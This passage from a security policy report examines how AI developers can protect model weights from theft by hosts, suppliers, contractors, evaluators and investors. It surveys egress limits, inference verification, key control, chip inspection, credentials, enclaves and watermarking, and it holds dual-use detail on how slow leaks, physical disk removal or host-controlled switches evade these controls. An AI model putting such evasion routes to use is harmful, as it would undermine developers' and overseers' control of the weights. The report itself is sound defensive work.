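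An intruder might also try to hide stolen data in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the model would have produced those answers. It also recommends that no message leave a server unless it matches an incoming request. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method that can check every response without letting false alarms accumulate. The method quickly caught the cruder attempts on all four models tested, but it failed to detect some very slow leaks within 250 responses. Such checks can usefully slow the theft of a large file, but they can't prevent a small secret from leaking.

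This kind of checking needs a trustworthy record of the traffic. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the nonprofit research institute MIRI, notes that Ulyssean (in 2025) and Amodo (in 2026) have built prototype network taps, devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. MIRI is interested in them mainly for verifying what AI chips are doing, but a developer could use the same equipment to check on its hosts.

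### Why the limit is weaker against a host

These calculations assume that the thief must use a connection that someone else controls. In a rented data center, the host often owns the switches that enforce the limit, so its staff may be able to raise the limit, exempt one machine or plug in another cable. The separate network for repairing servers is another way out for the weights. A developer could insist on installing its own limiting device, but the host could route traffic around it because the device would be in the host's building.

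The host's staff may not need a network to steal weights. A technician who removes a two-terabyte disk and leaves the building ten minutes later has moved data at about 27 gigabits per second without any network monitor recording it. Brown and colleagues explicitly excluded insiders with physical access from their analysis.

A technician who steals an encrypted disk gets nothing useful if the host doesn't have the key. No practical egress limit can stop a stolen key from getting out, because a typical key is only 256 bits long and crosses even a one-megabit connection in less than a thousandth of a second. A developer that rents its machines should therefore put control of its keys ahead of a stricter egress limit.

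### Checking chips, firmware and repairs

Suppliers are hard to constrain because developers can't do without their products. A developer can refuse to run firmware that the chip maker hasn't signed, but this doesn't help if the maker signs something malicious or loses control of its signing key. At SL4, RAND recommends auditing the source code of the hardware that employees' devices use. At SL5, it would have developers make their own hardware or accept it only from an extremely reliable source, which would rule out most of the market.

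Apple checks rented hardware unusually thoroughly. It has extended Private Cloud Compute, its system for answering iPhone users' AI requests, to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For the most sensitive components, Apple requires proof from at least two independent vendors that the software is genuine, so someone who stole one vendor's attestation key would still need another vendor's. Apple built this to protect users' data, but a developer could use the same checks before releasing the key that decrypts its weights. The developer would need Apple's bargaining power to get a host to agree.

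Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Sampling is good at finding a fault that every chip shares, but it can easily miss a few altered chips. If someone has tampered with one chip in 1,000, a sample of 100 has a 9.5% chance of including an altered one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. Tests on delivery also can't detect a device installed later, so the draft adds periodic inspections with X-rays and electrical tests, which take expensive chips out of service.

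The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and may erase their contents in response. Chipmakers can't add these protections after they finalize the design, so developers would need to negotiate for them years in advance, and only the largest customers are likely to succeed.

Repair and disposal are easier to control. A host can have two people present whenever someone opens a server, and destroy failed disks instead of returning them to the manufacturer. Chip makers can debug most crashes from reports that leave out the contents of memory. With these measures, repairs are slower, hosts lose refunds on disks and some faults take longer to find. Anthropic already has procedures for destroying storage media and buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors. It lists the destruction procedures under physical security, alongside office controls, and doesn't specify whether its hosts destroy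 their disks in the same way.

### Limiting contractors' credentials and data

Labeling contractors don't have the weights, so restricting their access mainly prevents information leaks and unauthorized use. Most of the useful measures are cheap and familiar. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends replacing API keys regularly and giving each person only the permissions their role requires. RAND also recommends limiting the number of requests from each set of credentials.

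A credential that worked only with the assigned model might have kept contractors from using Mythos Preview at all. If it had also expired after eight hours with no way to renew it, they would have lost access after eight hours instead of two weeks. A short lifetime doesn't help much if an intruder controls a worker's account and can request a new credential every morning, so the developer also needs a way to shut down the account immediately.

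Developers can also limit the data that an intruder could steal from a contractor. The intruder in the Cursor case found working logins in records that Cursor had shared with its host. An automated search for passwords might have allowed Cursor to remove them before sharing the records. A labeling firm can keep each project's instructions and staff separate so that one stolen account exposes only one project, though this makes it harder to move workers between projects.

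Giving Mythos Preview a random name, like METR's codenames, and its server a random address would have made the model much harder to find. But names and addresses tend to leak, so the server still has to check who is making each request and what they are allowed to use.

These practices are common in well-run companies, but their use in AI labeling seems uneven. No public trial has measured how much they reduce misuse by contractors, but they cost so little that a developer has little need to wait for one before adopting them.

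### Safer ways to evaluate models

Most outside evaluators already have only query access, but some need to retrain a model or study its internals. A developer could invite them to work on its premises, using machines it controls, so that no credentials have to leave the building. The evaluators would lose time to travel, and the company they were judging would be watching them work.

A secure enclave would let evaluators work remotely. They would submit programs to run beside the weights and get back only the results. Thiergart and colleagues would let evaluators retrain a model or study its internals only in such an enclave. They would also ban interactive coding there and require every program to be tested and digitally signed before it ran. An evaluator with less than a week, as Apollo and AISI had with one Claude model, could spend most of it waiting for approval. Developers would have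 to offer longer access to make this workable.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic considered confidential computing relevant to fine-tuning and research on a model's internals but left both uses out of their design. Evaluating frontier models in secure enclaves therefore remains largely a proposal.

Most of the changes since the incidents of summer 2026, including Anthropic's and AISI's new rules, concern internet access. On August 4, OpenAI promised to review within weeks how it identifies risky evaluations and what it expects of evaluators on isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. It also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on shared practices. Irregular was preparing a paper on containment. There is no public account of what the review changed.

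A shared standard would particularly help small evaluators, which now have to meet different conditions for each developer. It should cover credentials as thoroughly as internet access, because someone who steals an evaluator's key can use the model from elsewhere even if the test network is closed off.

### Marking copies to trace a leak

If recipients need their own copies of a model, a developer can watermark each copy, as Mistral apparently did. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that records the time and place of a copy, such as the data center that received it. Adding it to one layer of a small model took about a tenth of a second. They could still read the whole mark after retraining the model on 1.2 million tokens. They didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

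The mark identifies a site or an organization rather than a person, and the developer must obtain the stolen weights to read it. That is easy after a public leak like Mistral's, but a state that runs a stolen model on its own computers would never provide the file. Marks should therefore deter careless employees and customers much more than spies. Marking takes so little effort that a developer might as well mark each host's copy too, so that it could tell which host had leaked.

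### What investors need to know

A developer can limit investors' access by sending them less information. A budget can give total spending on computing without listing sites, suppliers or opening dates, and a board paper can state that an audit found serious problems without describing them. RAND recommends deciding in advance which details of the weight security system are sensitive. This would help the finance staff who prepare these documents. RAND also recommends vetting investors, but that wouldn't stop someone from hacking a vetted investor's email.

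Standard contracts already let companies withhold trade secrets, and some forbid sharing technical information with foreign investors. Developers could extend that exclusion to all investors and have it cover the locations of weights, the names of maintenance firms and the results of security tests. Investors would then be somewhat less able to judge whether the company was spending its money well. Directors should keep more access than ordinary shareholders because they are responsible for asking whether the security is good enough.

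An investor that also hosts the developer's models needs a barrier between its investment team and its technical staff. It could name the employees who may read the developer's reports, store the reports where its data-center and model-building staff can't open them, and let an outside auditor check the access records. The investment team then couldn't ask the company's engineers whether the developer's plans were realistic. At least one cloud company has claimed to separate its teams, but no public audit shows how well such a barrier works at any of Anthropic's or OpenAI's investors.

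### The measures compared

The entries for access and usefulness are judgments about a typical arrangement.

| Measure | Partner constrained | Access removed | Usefulness lost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Hosts | All host access to the model at the sites left out | Capacity, speed and spare sites | Recommended, strict version only proposed |
| Two-person approval | Hosts, to a limited extent | One person's ability to open the weights alone | Short delays | Deployed at Anthropic |
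| Developer-held keys | Hosts, recipients | Reading stored copies | Little, if the key server is reliable | Available in commercial designs |
| Confidential inference | Hosts, recipients | Reading a running model by ordinary means | A little speed, easier debugging, sometimes monitoring for misuse | Deployed for some models |
| Egress limit | Intruders at any site, hosts only weakly | Fast copying over a network | Little if loose, a lot if very strict | Preliminary version deployed at Anthropic |
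| Chip tests and inspections | Suppliers | None directly, but may expose tampering | Chips out of service | Proposed for SL5 |
| Controlled repair and disposal | Hosts, suppliers | Handling disks and servers alone | Slower repairs | Partly deployed |
| Narrow, expiring credentials | Contractors, evaluators | Use outside the assigned model, task or period | Very little | Deployed unevenly |
| Enclaves for deep evaluation | Evaluators | Any need for their own copy | Time and some independence | Proposed |
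| Marked copies | Recipients, hosts | None, but helps trace leaks | Almost none | Prototyped, and used in some form by Mistral |
| Less technical information | Investors | Details of sites, suppliers and security | Some oversight | Clauses in use, broader version proposed |
| Barriers between teams | Investors that are also hosts | Combining what each team knows | Some convenience | Claimed, no public audit |

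### A test that developers could run

RAND recommends that developers at SL4 make automated and manual attempts to steal their own weights. Anthropic hires outside specialists to attack its systems, but no published test has given the attackers the access that a host's employee has. A developer could run such a test without risking a real model by placing a file of random numbers at one of its hosts, with the same size and protection as the weights. A team with an ordinary technician's badge and permissions would then try to steal the file.

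The host would have to agree to the test, and a few servers would be unavailable for some days. The developer could keep the method secret and still publish whether the team succeeded and how long it took anyone to notice. By repeating the test at each host, the developer would also learn which one most needed to improve.
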